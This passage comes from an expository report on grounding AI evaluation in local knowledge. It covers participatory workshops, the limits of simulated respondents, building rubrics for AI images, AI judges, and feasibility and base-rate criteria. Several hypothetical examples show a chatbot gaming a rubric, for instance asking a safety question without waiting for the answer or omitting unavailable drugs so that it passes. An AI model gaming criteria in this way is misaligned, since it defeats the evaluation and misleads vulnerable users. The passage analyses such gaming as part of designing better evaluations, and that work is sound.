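Qadri and colleagues concede that thin measures are still useful. For example, there is only one Lotus Tower, so a simple check can show whether an image gets its shape right. They want both kinds of evaluation, each used for the dimensions it suits, and leave it to later studies to confirm which dimensions those are.

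The study gives good evidence that a single accuracy score misses things people care about. Its support for using local judges is more indirect, because participants believed that outsiders would judge the images less well, but no outsiders judged the same images. The researchers also created the five dimensions from the transcripts, and another team might have divided the comments differently.

### What to record

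A rating alone is little use for writing criteria. When a STELA participant said a reply came across as judgemental and mean, the researchers could write a rule against rudeness, which they could not have done from a score of two out of seven. They also kept participants' reasons alongside the rules so the expert reviewers could see where each rule came from.

Evaluators should also record disagreements, what kind of person held each view, and the date. One participant in Qadri and colleagues' study thought an image looked like Pakistan in the 1970s, and today's descriptions will also become outdated.

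Most elicitation records only what people think of an output. Schwartz, in *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, recommends also recording what users do next, for example by giving them realistic scenarios and observing whether they rely on the system too much. A woman might rate a chatbot's answer highly and still not call the number it gave her, which only a record of her actions would reveal.

Using AI to sort the transcripts is also risky. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that, when coding interviews, language models made errors that varied with the interviewee's refugee status, gender and education. If those errors persist in newer models, automatic coding could distort what the least powerful interviewees said. A person who knows the place should check a sample of the coded transcripts from each group.

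### Whether a few people can speak for a community

Both studies used purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they are likely to know rather than at random. Qadri and colleagues say they never meant 11 people to speak for Sri Lanka, and they don't claim that the results hold elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues, who held workshops to write rubrics for AI images, likewise say that their small convenience sample doesn't support claims about an entire community.

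Even a small group will probably include someone with any given common concern, though it could easily miss a rare one. If 11 people were a random sample and 30% of the population had a certain concern, there would be only about a 2% chance that nobody in the group had it. If 10% had it, that chance would be about 31%. But if about half the group held a view, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Purposive samples aren't random, so these figures are only a guide. A well-chosen group may do better at finding rare concerns, but it gives no sound basis for a percentage.

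A small group is therefore enough to propose criteria. One person who knows that women go to the press club to protest can spot an error that a large group of outsiders would miss, and others can then confirm it. But whether a community prefers traditional clothes in pictures depends on how many people agree, so an evaluator who wants to claim this needs a survey, or at least more groups chosen in a different way.

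Participation can be only for show, however large the sample. *The Right to AI* (2025) calls this "participation-washing". *The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that people tend to experience participation as tokenistic when it begins after the goals and datasets are fixed. It recommends that cities involve residents when commissioning and buying AI, not only when collecting feedback afterwards. According to research that *Participatory AI* (2025) reviews, most participation currently comes after developers have made the main design decisions, and most projects only inform or consult people.

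One argument for lighter forms of participation is that they take less of people's time. Johnson and colleagues chose one-time workshops partly for this reason, although they accept that such workshops can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay too little. Giving participants full control also has problems. When Bergman and colleagues had experts review the STELA rules against legal standards and human rights, the experts found some conflicts with what participants wanted.

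A practical test of participation is whether anything participants said could have changed the result. By this test, Qadri and colleagues' participants influenced the evaluation, because they supplied the prompts and their comments produced the dimensions. They had no guaranteed influence on the image models, since the paper leaves that step to future work. STELA's participants influenced the rules but didn't write them, and the paper doesn't report that any chatbot adopted them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would record what people contributed and what changed because of it. The ledger can't force a developer to act on those contributions, but a record showing that nothing changed would make it harder to present a consultation as a partnership.

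### Language models in place of participants

Finding and paying people takes time, and some companies offer a way to skip this step. In 2023 a startup called Synthetic Users advertised user research "without the users". The usual method, which researchers often call silicon sampling, is to give a language model a description of a person, such as their age, job and country, and ask it to answer as that person would.

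The case for simulating people's opinions with AI has improved with better models. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between a group's opinions and the national figure. The models got the direction right about 79% to 83% of the time, with half credit where they predicted no difference. A conventional statistical model based on demographics got 77%, so the language models added fairly little. In Chile, González-Bustamante (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, found that simulated answers were more than 90% accurate on questions about trust, but accuracy varied a lot between questions.

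Simulation is much worse at capturing individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave language models real Americans' answers to over 500 questions to create a "digital twin" of each person. They ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only 0.20 across 164 outcomes, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins were no more accurate than simulations based on a short demographic profile, though they were slightly better at telling people apart. They were also less accurate for people with less education and income, who are the people who matter most for many local criteria.

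Peng and colleagues also estimated that the twins' average answer was roughly as close to the truth as the average from ten real people. So even for simple averages, simulating more than a thousand people was about as informative as holding one workshop. The main results used GPT-4.1, which is now old, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

Matching national averages can also make a simulation look more local than it is. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated survey respondents in 30 European countries. Adding the country's name to a profile greatly improved the match with national averages, but adding more detail about the person brought no consistent gain. Averaging real answers from neighbouring countries gave a better estimate of a country's average than any of the simulations. Wang used two small models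 that are far behind the best, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The pattern is still a reason for caution when simulating a district, because a model can match a country's averages while capturing almost nothing about the people in it.

Newer models still understate malice and overstate virtue. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) includes tests showing this in four Claude models from October 2026, among them Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. An evaluator who wants to know how officials demand bribes, or how a husband might punish his wife for complaining, needs people who will describe malice accurately.

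All these studies compare models with people's answers in surveys or experiments, while elicitation depends more on open conversation. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, asked 19 researchers to repeat one of their past interviews, with GPT-4 Turbo playing the participant. Many were impressed at first because the answers resembled what real people had told them. After several turns, they noticed that the model gave a lot of detail with little depth. It listed concerns neatly where people had told stories, gone off on tangents or cried. When one researcher described a low-income Latina student who had got into an elite university, the model's answers dwelt on what her community lacked. The researchers knew they were talking to a machine, which may have made them more critical. Current models are also much better at telling a convincing story.

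But a better story would not solve the problem. When a counsellor says that the Protection Officer is never in on Mondays, she is reporting something she has seen, and an evaluator can check it. A model playing a counsellor may say the same about an officer it has made up. Tacit knowledge is by definition mostly absent from the text that models learn from, so simulation is least reliable for the knowledge that evaluators most need to get from people. This argument would be somewhat weaker if models had access to local records and conversations, but someone would still have to collect those from real people.

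Another objection to simulation applies even when it is accurate. Kapania and colleagues' interviewees worried that simulation removes people's ability to consent, refuse or change the subject. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that simulating a community is extractive when it takes value from people's experience without their consent or a meaningful role in how others use it. Even a perfect simulation of the woman who wrote to the chatbot would give her no say in what counts as a good answer.

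Simulation may still be useful as preparation. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, think it can help researchers choose between study designs before testing them on people. For firm conclusions, they prefer combining simulated answers with a sample of human ones and correcting statistically for the differences, which still requires asking people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated respondents to look for questions that different groups might misunderstand, and *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) uses them to let interviewers practise. An evaluator could rehearse questions this way before interviewing a counsellor.

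Researchers can also use language models to ask questions rather than answer them. In *What are human values* (2024), a model interviews people about what they value in particular situations. This could make it cheaper to reach more people in more languages, and the answers would still come from the people themselves. It would suit someone who can talk freely on a phone, but a woman whose husband reads her messages would probably be safer talking to a counsellor in person.

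## Turning descriptions into criteria

Interviews and workshops produce transcripts, which an evaluator can't use directly to score a chatbot. Someone has to decide which remarks become criteria, how to word them and what to do with the rest. This work covers two steps of the measurement chain, defining what to measure (systematization) and turning the definition into a rubric (operationalization). The study of AI-generated images by Johnson and colleagues illustrates the process well because they published their workshop scripts, six finished rubrics and the results for individual items.

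### From remarks to yes-or-no items

Johnson and colleagues wanted to measure whether images were "culturally appropriate", and let each community decide what that meant. Between December 2024 and April 2025 they held online workshops with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala, neighbouring states in South India. Members of the research team who belonged to these communities chose two objects for each community. The British objects were a guide cane, held diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Tamil objects were a board game called Pallanguzhi and a drum called the Mridangam. The Kerala objects were the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

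The blind participants took part one at a time, each with a partner they already knew, who was usually sighted. The facilitator read out a description of each image, and the partner could add to it. A blind member of the team had written a template for these descriptions, so that every description of a cane included its shape, material and colour.

Participants looked at a mix of AI-generated images and real photographs. They imagined that a media company wanted pictures for people's slides, and said which of the images it could show, which it should never show, and why. They then listed what a correct picture had to include, how much each feature could vary, and which features mattered most.

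One image showed a brown wooden cane with a curved grip. Participants repeatedly objected when a picture looked like some other object, such as a walking stick. When the facilitator asked why, they explained that most people who use walking sticks are sighted. They found such pictures misleading and disappointing, because the pictures didn't show the distinct material culture of blindness.

The researchers split remarks like these into criteria and justifications. A criterion had to be visible, such as a wooden body. The justification was the reason it mattered, in this case that the picture showed an object sighted people use. Grouping the criteria by justification produced two themes for the cane: a blind person must be able to use the object, and nobody should confuse it with a more dominant object, such as one that mainly sighted people use.

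Finally, they wrote each criterion as a condition that an image either meets or fails. The first theme has five: the cane isn't deformed, doesn't have a curved handle, is a stick about five feet long, has white sections, and has a tip at the bottom. The second theme rules out wooden walking sticks and decorative stripes like those on a candy cane. An image is appropriate only if it meets all seven criteria.

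Many remarks never became criteria. The researchers left out features that participants thought less essential or strongly disagreed about, though there are other ways to handle contested criteria. The main example is red reflective tape on canes, which some participants accepted and others didn't. The team learned in the workshops that a red band often signals that the user is deafblind. The rubric has no criterion for tape, so a picture gets the same score with or without it.

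The item about candy canes suggests how much a rubric depends on the images people see. Someone describing a cane from memory would probably not think to rule out candy canes, but image generators draw them. A rubric could therefore go out of date as generators start to make new mistakes. This hadn't happened by the time of the study, when images from newer models that participants had never seen still failed some of the rubrics' criteria. One of these models, GPT Image-1, tended to add patterns to the body of the Mridangam, which the drum's rubric already ruled out.

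### Checking a rubric against people's judgments

To check whether the rubrics were valid, the researchers applied them by hand to the 84 workshop images and compared the results with the participants' majority view. The two matched on over 80% of the images. Participants disagreed with each other on 33% of the images, so no rubric could have satisfied everyone.

This is a weak test, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because they wrote the rubrics using the same images and judgments. A proper test would need new images and judgments.

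Another problem is that most of the images were bad. According to the study's published rates, the majority accepted about 24 of the 84, so rejecting every image would have matched the majority's judgment 71% of the time. The rubrics matched it about 85% of the time. They were most useful for the Kasavu saree, where participants accepted half of the images and the rubric still matched their judgments on 81%. The Mridangam rubric rejected all 16 workshop images. This matched participants' judgments on 88% of them, but gives no evidence that the rubric can identify a good picture of the drum.

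The rubrics were also stricter than the people, passing fewer images than the majority did for all four Indian objects. Participants accepted 4 of the 16 boats, for instance, while the rubric passed one. Part of the reason is probably that a single missing feature fails an image under the rubric, whereas people can accept a picture they like despite a small mistake. Another is that the Indian participants could answer "needs improvement", which the researchers counted as acceptance.

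### Letting a model write or apply the rubric

Workshops take time, and developers often ask a language model to write the rubric instead. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write six rubrics and compared them with their own.

The model did fairly well on the Kasavu saree, although it accepted silk where participants insisted on cotton. For Pallanguzhi, it required exactly seven pits in each row, while participants explained that the number can vary from five to seven. Its cane rubric required a red band, which the blind participants couldn't agree on.

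GPT-4o did worst on the braille notetaker. Its criteria required a screen "for visual feedback", which a blind person can't use and many of these devices don't have. They also included rows of raised dots without specifying how to arrange them. Readable braille comes in cells with two columns and three or four rows, so an image covered in random bumps could have met this condition.

This comparison used one rubric per object, written by a model that is now far behind the best, and the research team itself judged the differences. Current models may well describe a braille notetaker's appearance correctly. But even if a model had complete information about an object, a community would still have to choose which of several accurate pictures it wanted others to see.

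Johnson and colleagues suggest a compromise that would require fewer workshops. Community members would read a model's draft, and the researchers would hold full workshops only if it was badly wrong. This seems sensible, though reviewers may find it easier to spot an error than an omission. A blind reader would immediately notice the demand for a screen, but it takes more effort to notice that GPT-4o's drum rubric omits the black circular membrane, which the Mridangam needs for its tone.

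The team also tested GPT-4o as an AI judge, meaning a model that applies a rubric to another model's outputs. They generated 300 new images, 50 of each object, with five image models. For each rubric, the team member who had led its workshops marked every item by hand, and GPT-4o marked the same items five times. Its final verdict agreed with the human one on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object.

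These figures look better than they are, because most of the new images failed too. The human markers accepted 40% of the canes, no more than 18% of any other object and none of the boats. A judge that rejected everything would have matched GPT-4o on the saree and beaten it on four other objects, including the braille notetaker (92% to 82%). GPT-4o was clearly better only on the cane, with 84% against 60%.

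The results for individual items on the cane rubric show where GPT-4o went wrong:

| Item | Images that failed it, of 50 | Share of those failures GPT-4o detected |
|---|---|---|
| No deformed canes | 9 | 11% |
| No curved handles | 21 | 72% |
| Shaped like a long stick | 16 | 44% |
| White sections on the body | 0 | No failures to detect |
| A tip at the bottom | 3 | 33% |
| No wooden walking sticks | 0 | No failures to detect |
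| No decorative stripes | 10 | 84% |

GPT-4o missed nearly all the deformed canes. It could still get the overall verdict right, because an image fails if it fails any item and a deformed cane often has other faults. But it would have misled a developer who wanted to know what to fix.

The study gives cane colour as an example of an item that GPT-4o marked accurately, with 98% agreement. But every cane in the set had white sections, so a judge that always answered yes would have scored 100%. To test whether an AI judge can apply an item, an evaluator needs enough images that fail it.

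GPT-4o agreed with the human marker more than 80% of the time on 44% of the 48 items. On 10% of the items, they agreed less than half the time, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no question. Many of the worst items involved shape or arrangement. GPT-4o and the human agreed only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid cells, and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. These were often the features participants cared about most. Other items may be impossible to judge from a picture, such as whether a drumhead is animal skin or which wood a game board is made of.

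The researchers used GPT-4o without adjusting it or rewording items that were hard for it. Newer models probably recognize shapes better, so these percentages are weak evidence about current AI judges. But they show that a single overall agreement rate can hide a judge's failure on the items people care about.

The rubrics were more informative when applied by hand. They showed that 90% of GPT Image-1's images of canes passed, compared with none from another model, Flux.1 Dev. They also showed why images failed. For example, all of GPT Image-1's failed images of braille notetakers had invalid braille, while some of Flux.1 Dev's had no braille.

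### Criteria for what people do with an answer

The items in the cane rubric all describe the output. Many local concerns are about what happens afterwards, such as whether staff trust a system too much, and nobody can check that by looking at an image or reading a reply. For these concerns, Holmes and colleagues propose a process called context specification, which an organisation carries out before it chooses any test.

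The organisation first collects concerns from the people who choose the system, use it or live with its effects. It groups these concerns into named constructs and works out what someone could observe for each one. It then writes up the results in a context brief, which covers who is involved, where the system enters their work, what constraints and habits they have, and which decision the evaluation should inform. The brief also lists open questions and whether a computer test could settle each one or someone has to watch people using the system.

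The most important part of the brief connects items, constructs and indicators. An item is a concern in roughly the words of the person who raised it. A construct is the quality behind the concern, and an indicator is something observable that would show whether the concern is justified.

The worked example is an imaginary public rail company that wants AI to help it hire. The company has 1,000 employees, recruits controllers for safety-critical posts in 20 regions, and is short of time. It has bought a tool that ranks applicants and a chatbot that answers questions about them. One item covers whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing important skills, and its construct is over-reliance.

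Before choosing indicators, Holmes and colleagues describe how the harm might occur, which they call a linking mechanism. Busy recruiters may trust the top-ranked applicants by default. They may also read the chatbot's summary before the application, so that the summary affects how they interpret it. The operator could therefore record, for example, how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the summary first, none of which a test of the ranking model alone would show.

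The same method would work for the woman who asked how to be safe without sending her husband to jail. Her question is the item, and the construct could be respect for the conditions a user sets. One indicator is whether the reply explains which steps could lead to his arrest, which a marker can check by reading the reply. Another is whether women who get such a reply later contact a counsellor. An evaluator could learn this only by following what they do, with their consent and without putting them at risk.

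The rail example illustrates the process but doesn't test it, so there is no evidence yet that writing a context brief leads to better evaluations or better hiring. Holmes and colleagues accept that an invented case can't capture the politics and history of a real organisation, and they want others to try the process in real ones. The process also depends on accurate internal documents and on staff who can draw out concerns, and Holmes and colleagues warn that many organisations lack one or the other.

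Another weakness of the example is that it names job applicants as an affected group but describes interviews only with recruiters, hiring managers and senior leaders. The sample brief doesn't list applicants as stakeholders either. Fairness is one of the four constructs, so the operator would define fairness without asking any of the applicants it ranks, much as the hospice committee evaluated its volunteers without asking patients.

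*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) makes context specification the first of six evaluation stages. In the other five, evaluators design the test, run it, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers, and keep monitoring the system. Each stage ends with a document that the next one starts from, so a reader should be able to trace a final figure back to the concern behind it.

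Their example is also hypothetical. School leaders, teachers and the community worry about a classroom chatbot. The evaluators express this worry as a construct: teachers and students might leave their own decisions and judgments to the chatbot. In the second stage, they narrow the construct to changes in how people review content and hand over decisions.

The school and the rail operator both end up with a construct called over-reliance, although a recruiter who trusts a ranking has a different problem from a pupil who stops thinking. A shared name makes it easier to compare places, but an indicator that works in one place may not work in another. An evaluator who counted how often pupils overrode the chatbot could miss those who never tried the exercise themselves.

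### From a brief to a testing programme

Context specification and the six-stage lifecycle both come from the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University in the United States. FRAME grew out of a working group that Humane Intelligence, an organisation that works on AI evaluation, launched in 2024. It aims to give people who have to make decisions about AI, such as the heads of public agencies, evidence about how others actually use it. Few organisations could afford to collect this evidence alone.

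Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe its two main components. In the "testing sandbox", large panels of people carry out realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems and report what they did, including when they got confused, worked around a problem or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions cover the same tasks without human participants. A "metrics hub" turns the results into indicators, such as how much work people have to redo and which groups must work harder for the same result.

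FRAME's rubrics begin with observation. Evaluators sort what panellists do into categories such as reliance, workarounds and abandonment, and the scores measure how often each occurs in different groups. By contrast, the cane rubric began with people's opinions of what was good. Observation alone doesn't settle which behaviours are bad, because a recruiter who ignores the AI may be wasting time or preventing a mistake.

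An AI judge applies the same rubrics to the same sessions. Schwartz and Waters treat its labels as a baseline to compare with human labels, not as the truth. GPT-4o's trouble with bent canes suggests this is wise.

FRAME recreates workplaces in the sandbox instead of collecting data inside them. It can recruit specialised panels, such as qualified nurses, and give them tasks that resemble their work. This protects patients and private records but removes some local context. A panel of nurses could show how nurses respond to a wrong answer, but not which drugs a particular clinic ran out of last week. Someone would have to find that out locally and write it into the task.

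Organisations can pay for trials of their own uses of AI. They may propose questions, while the university's policies govern the methods, the analysis and the decision to publish. This should protect the findings from the sponsor's influence, but it gives communities without money no clear way to choose the question.

FRAME is still mostly a design. Schwartz and Waters are deliberately waiting to set the exact formulas for its indicators until members have validated them. Virginia State University's page, *FRAME*, explains the programme's aims, leadership and membership but lists no trial results.

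### Turning objections into reusable criteria

Workshops and context briefs produce criteria for one object or one workplace. Another approach is to collect people's objections while they use a system and build them into the criteria it applies for the next person. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tried this with a tool for anticipating the risks of new AI products.

A user describes a product, and RiskLens searches a collection of 2,034 past AI incidents and recommends those that might hold lessons for it. The first version compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the type of user. It also measured how similar their written descriptions were.

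Tang and colleagues then asked 21 people with AI experience, including graduate students and researchers, to assess a product with it. Participants talked through their reasoning and told an AI interviewer whether the recommended incidents were relevant. One pointed out that privacy law differs between Europe and the United States, and that an incident about consent might not apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent. Another was troubled by an incident in which companies received sensitive data, such as an HIV diagnosis, without the person's agreement.

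The researchers turned the remarks about what to consider into 13 new features, including the country, the legal rules, vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the kind of data. The remarks about how to judge became new instructions for the AI judge that evaluates the recommendations. For example, it now has to consider whether a difference in law makes an incident irrelevant, and whether there is harm to individuals and society as well as to the company.

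The AI judge, again GPT-4o, compared RiskLens's recommendations with those from a simple search for similar text. It preferred RiskLens in 86.2% of comparisons before the changes and 91.4% afterwards. The increase doesn't show that the new features improved the tool, because the judge's criteria changed at the same time. The features and the criteria came from the same participants, so the new criteria favored the kind of information the researchers had just added. A human check of 50 comparisons found 86% agreement with GPT-4o, but one of the researchers did the check, and it was part of the original evaluation.

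RiskLens learned the weight of each feature from relevance scores that GPT-4o had assigned. Several participants had stressed the importance of the country, yet its weight ranked 19th out of 21. A match in the type of deployment, such as a web or mobile app, counted almost ten times as much. The low weight means that the country had little influence on GPT-4o's scores after accounting for the other features, not that national law hardly matters to risk. An evaluator can therefore add a local fact to a scoring system and find that it barely changes the result. To prevent this, the people who raised the fact should also have a say in its weight.

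The participants were not chosen from the places where the products would be used, so the criteria aren't fully local. The same procedure could collect objections from counsellors in one district, but someone would still have to check whether the resulting criteria improved the recommendations there.

### What a checklist leaves out

The participant who talked about consent said the incident matters unless the company already has informed consent. RiskLens records only whether a product and an incident fall into the same category for each feature, so it leaves out this condition. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that recording that a safeguard is present doesn't fully show whether it would stop a particular failure.

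A rubric can keep some conditions if they are written into it. The rubric for the Chundan Vallam requires the oarsmen to sit facing the stern, but an image without oarsmen passes that item automatically. This works when a marker can see whether the condition holds. It is harder when the condition is a fact about a company or a district that doesn't appear in the output.

When a description is turned into a criterion, its reasons are harder to preserve than its conditions. A member of Johnson and colleagues' team who had not taken part in the workshops applied each rubric to the 300 new images. The results matched the facilitator's on at least 88% of images for five of the objects, but on only 64% for the cane. GPT-4o had agreed with the facilitator about the canes more often than this team member did.

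Some of these disagreements came from careless wording. The cane rubric asks for "sections" that are white. One marker took this to mean at least two, but the author meant that one white section was enough. Changing a few words would fix this.

One item in the saree rubric, which rules out "heavy embellishments", had a deeper problem. The colleague took it to forbid all decoration, and the two markers agreed on that item only 58% of the time. The facilitator remembered that participants liked a woven pattern in the gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The item leaves out this distinction. The facilitator knew about it because she had been there with the participants, but most people who apply a rubric won't have that context.

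Johnson and colleagues suggest giving markers example images and guidance on borderline cases. They also gave GPT-4o the themes with the items, so it had at least a short version of the reasons. But a marker couldn't tell from a theme about keeping the object recognisable which decoration is acceptable, so they would also need the justification for each item.

Turning descriptions into criteria can lose a preference even when participants agree on it. Braille notetakers commonly have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. The blind participants consistently preferred pictures with braille keyboards, which emphasise touch and fit their campaigns for more public spending on accessible technology. The final item accepts both kinds. This is defensible because a stricter item would fail accurate pictures of real devices. But an image generator could draw only ordinary keyboards and get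 full marks, and the scores would not show that blind participants preferred braille ones. A separate item that doesn't count towards the pass mark could record the preference.

Leaving out the red tape is a more serious issue because it may affect some people more than others. Johnson and colleagues warn that a rubric with only the agreed features could repeat the dominant view within a community. For a deafblind person, the tape may be what makes the picture represent them. A note beside the rubric could at least record that participants disagreed about the tape, so that a developer wouldn't assume nobody cared about it.

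Similar losses would occur in a rubric for advice on domestic violence. Suppose a counsellor explains that she always asks first whether the husband reads his wife's phone, and an evaluator turns this into the criterion "asks whether it is safe to talk". A chatbot could meet it by asking that question at the start of every reply, then listing shelters and court procedures without waiting for an answer. An evaluator with only the checklist would have to give it the mark, but one who also had the counsellor's explanation would see that the husband could later find the advice on the phone, and could rewrite the criterion to require the chatbot to wait for the wife's answer.

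## Resource constraints and local conditions as criteria

A chatbot that waits for the wife's answer could still refer her to a Protection Officer whom her state never appointed. The reply would meet the counsellor's criterion, but she would have nobody to see. A feasibility criterion would rule out such a reply because it requires that people can act on an output with the staff, drugs, money, connectivity and devices they have.

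### Whether people can follow the advice

In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a farmer in Kenya who has had a bad year. She speaks to an AI app in Kikuyu and photographs her maize leaves. The app confirms that the crop has fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae devastate crops across Africa. The app uses the right language and makes the right diagnosis, so it would do well on most tests. But in the words of the article's subtitle, "Knowing the problem doesn't pay for the solution," and the farmer still loses the maize if she can't afford to treat the field.

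The criterion "the advice is feasible" is too vague for a marker to apply, especially one in another country. Splitting it into a general rule and a local list helps. A rule for clinics might require that every drug the reply recommends either is on the clinic's stock list or comes with an alternative that is. Many clinics can use the same rule, each with its own list. Somebody has to date each list and keep it current.

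The rule also needs careful wording, because a chatbot could pass it by never mentioning a drug that the clinic lacks, and the patient would not learn that a better treatment is available in the next town. A fairer criterion would require the chatbot to name the better treatment, explain where to get it, and suggest what to do in the meantime.

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) draw on a decade of work at Eticas, an organisation that audits AI systems. They point out that a landslide warning helps only to the extent that the state can get it from a dashboard to a village and protect the people there. In several of their evaluations, the most serious problems they found were outside the model, such as institutions that lacked the staff or authority to respond to its outputs. They therefore want evaluators to assess a system together with the capacity it depends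 on.

### What people would have without the system

A chatbot's legal advice may look poor compared with a good lawyer's and still be much better than what a person could have worked out alone. Evaluators use the term "counterfactual" for what would have happened without the system. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), a guide for people who build AI tools for poorer countries, warns that the counterfactual isn't always "nothing". It could be a simpler chatbot, a human teacher or a paper form, and only someone who knows the place can say which.

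For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about language models in law, education and journalism. People in poorer regions tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks and to be more positive about them. Where institutions were already overstretched, models had started to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists. The study averaged two or three interviews per country, so it can't show how common this is, but it gives useful examples of what the models replace.

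Lawyers don't take part in Singapore's small claims tribunals, and a chatbot gives people legal information that helps them file their documents. Many of them would otherwise have to manage alone, even though Singapore is rich. An evaluator therefore has to look at the particular service, because a country's income doesn't show what help people would have without an AI system.

When no professional is available, using a model has both more benefit and more risk. A South African journalist who uses a model to write up a cricket match has an editor who can catch mistakes. Someone who files a claim on a chatbot's advice may have nobody to check that advice, and could lose the case as a result. Popken and Raman likewise conclude that the more ambitious uses expand people's opportunities while making harm more likely and more severe.

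An evaluator should therefore report separately whether the system improves on what people have now and whether it stays below a limit on serious harm that is the same for everyone. The comparison alone could be used to excuse almost any system for people who have very little, on the grounds that it is better than nothing. But an evaluator who checks only the limit might reject a tool without noticing that its users would be worse off without it.

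The comparison also has to include people who can't use the system. Interviewees described schools in some regions of Mexico with one computer for the whole building, and some teachers had received no guidance on language models. If an AI tutor raised test scores by nine points among the third of pupils who could use it, the average gain across all pupils would be three points, and the gap between pupils who could use it and those who couldn't would grow.

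None of the AI companies that Popken and Raman spoke to said they had evaluated harms in numerous countries at once.

### Career advice for ten African countries

Advice can refer to a country in detail and still assume resources that people there don't have. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (Eze, Lunn and Berhane, 2025) used standardised prompts to ask six models (ChatGPT 4, DeepSeek, Gemini, Claude 3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) what employers expect of new computing graduates in Egypt, South Africa, Tunisia, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, Kenya, Benin, Ghana and Zambia. The study analysed 60 responses, which works out at one per model for each country.

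Each response received three scores. Technical coverage measured how fully it dealt with the skills in *Computing Curricula 2020*, an international framework for computing degrees. Contextual awareness measured whether it took account of local industry, languages, national policies and institutions. Overall relevance combined both of these with the response's depth and its balance between technical and other skills.

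The models consistently covered technical skills such as programming and cloud computing, but contextual awareness averaged 35.4%. Llama scored 4.47 out of 5 and DeepSeek 4.25, ahead of ChatGPT 4 at 3.90 and Claude at 3.46. Openness doesn't explain the difference. Llama and DeepSeek are open models, which a university can download and adapt, but so is Mistral, which scored 0 out of 4 for context.

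Eze and colleagues also found that the models' technical recommendations assumed that infrastructure was available, which left a gap between the recommendations and local conditions. To practise cloud computing, for example, a student needs electricity and a steady connection to rented computers elsewhere. Recommending it may still be right, because employers may want the skill, but a student with an unreliable connection also needs advice on how to learn it.

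The study's own measure of context has a similar gap, because its definition doesn't list electricity, internet connection, devices or cost. A response could score well for context by naming Nairobi employers and Kenya's AI policy, yet recommend a course that the student can't load. A separate feasibility item, such as "gives a way to learn each skill on a shared computer with an unreliable connection", would catch this.

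The scores are weak evidence about current models. All six models are old, and a model can give a different answer each time, so one response per country is little basis for ranking them. The study also doesn't show whether students who followed the advice found jobs. The distinction between advice that mentions a place and advice that fits its resources doesn't depend on the scores or on job outcomes.

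### Why a flag means different things in different places

Where staff are scarce, they have to choose whom to see first, and many AI systems flag people for them. How far staff can trust a flag depends on how common the condition is among the people the system checks (the base rate).

Developers often describe such a system with two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone. Suppose both are 90%, and two clinics each use the system on 1,000 people:

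| | Clinic where 20% have the condition | Clinic where 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 9 |
| False flags | 80 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 8% |
| People with the condition whom it misses | 20 | 1 |

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

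The system is identical in both clinics, but nearly everyone in the second is healthy, so a 10% error rate among healthy people produces far more false flags than there are real cases. Staff would have to follow up 12 flags to find one person with the condition, compared with about 1.4 in the first clinic. A hospital with its own laboratory might manage that, but a clinic with one nurse might not, and the nurse could reasonably start to ignore the flags.

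By contrast, a "no flag" result is less reliable in the first clinic, where nearly 3% of unflagged people have the condition, than in the second, where only about 0.1% do.

A benchmark of the system alone can't show any of this, but an evaluator who knows the local base rate can use it to set a criterion. If a clinic needs at least half of its flags to be right, this system meets that requirement only where at least 10% of people have the condition. For 69% of flags to be right in the second clinic, as in the first, the system's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.6%.

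These figures assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, and an evaluator should check that assumption too. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite audits in which commercial face and speech recognition did much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks.

### What a decade of audits found

Few people have published outside checks of AI systems already in use in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments by outsiders in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The team found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

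The number depends on what qualifies as an independent audit. GobLab, a Chilean university group, has assessed more than a dozen public systems, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't count these assessments because GobLab published only summaries. Including them would still leave most systems unexamined. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a review of 176 academic audits of systems open to the public, found a similar concentration on Western Europe, North America and data in English. Researchers anywhere can test these systems, so lack of access doesn't explain the concentration.

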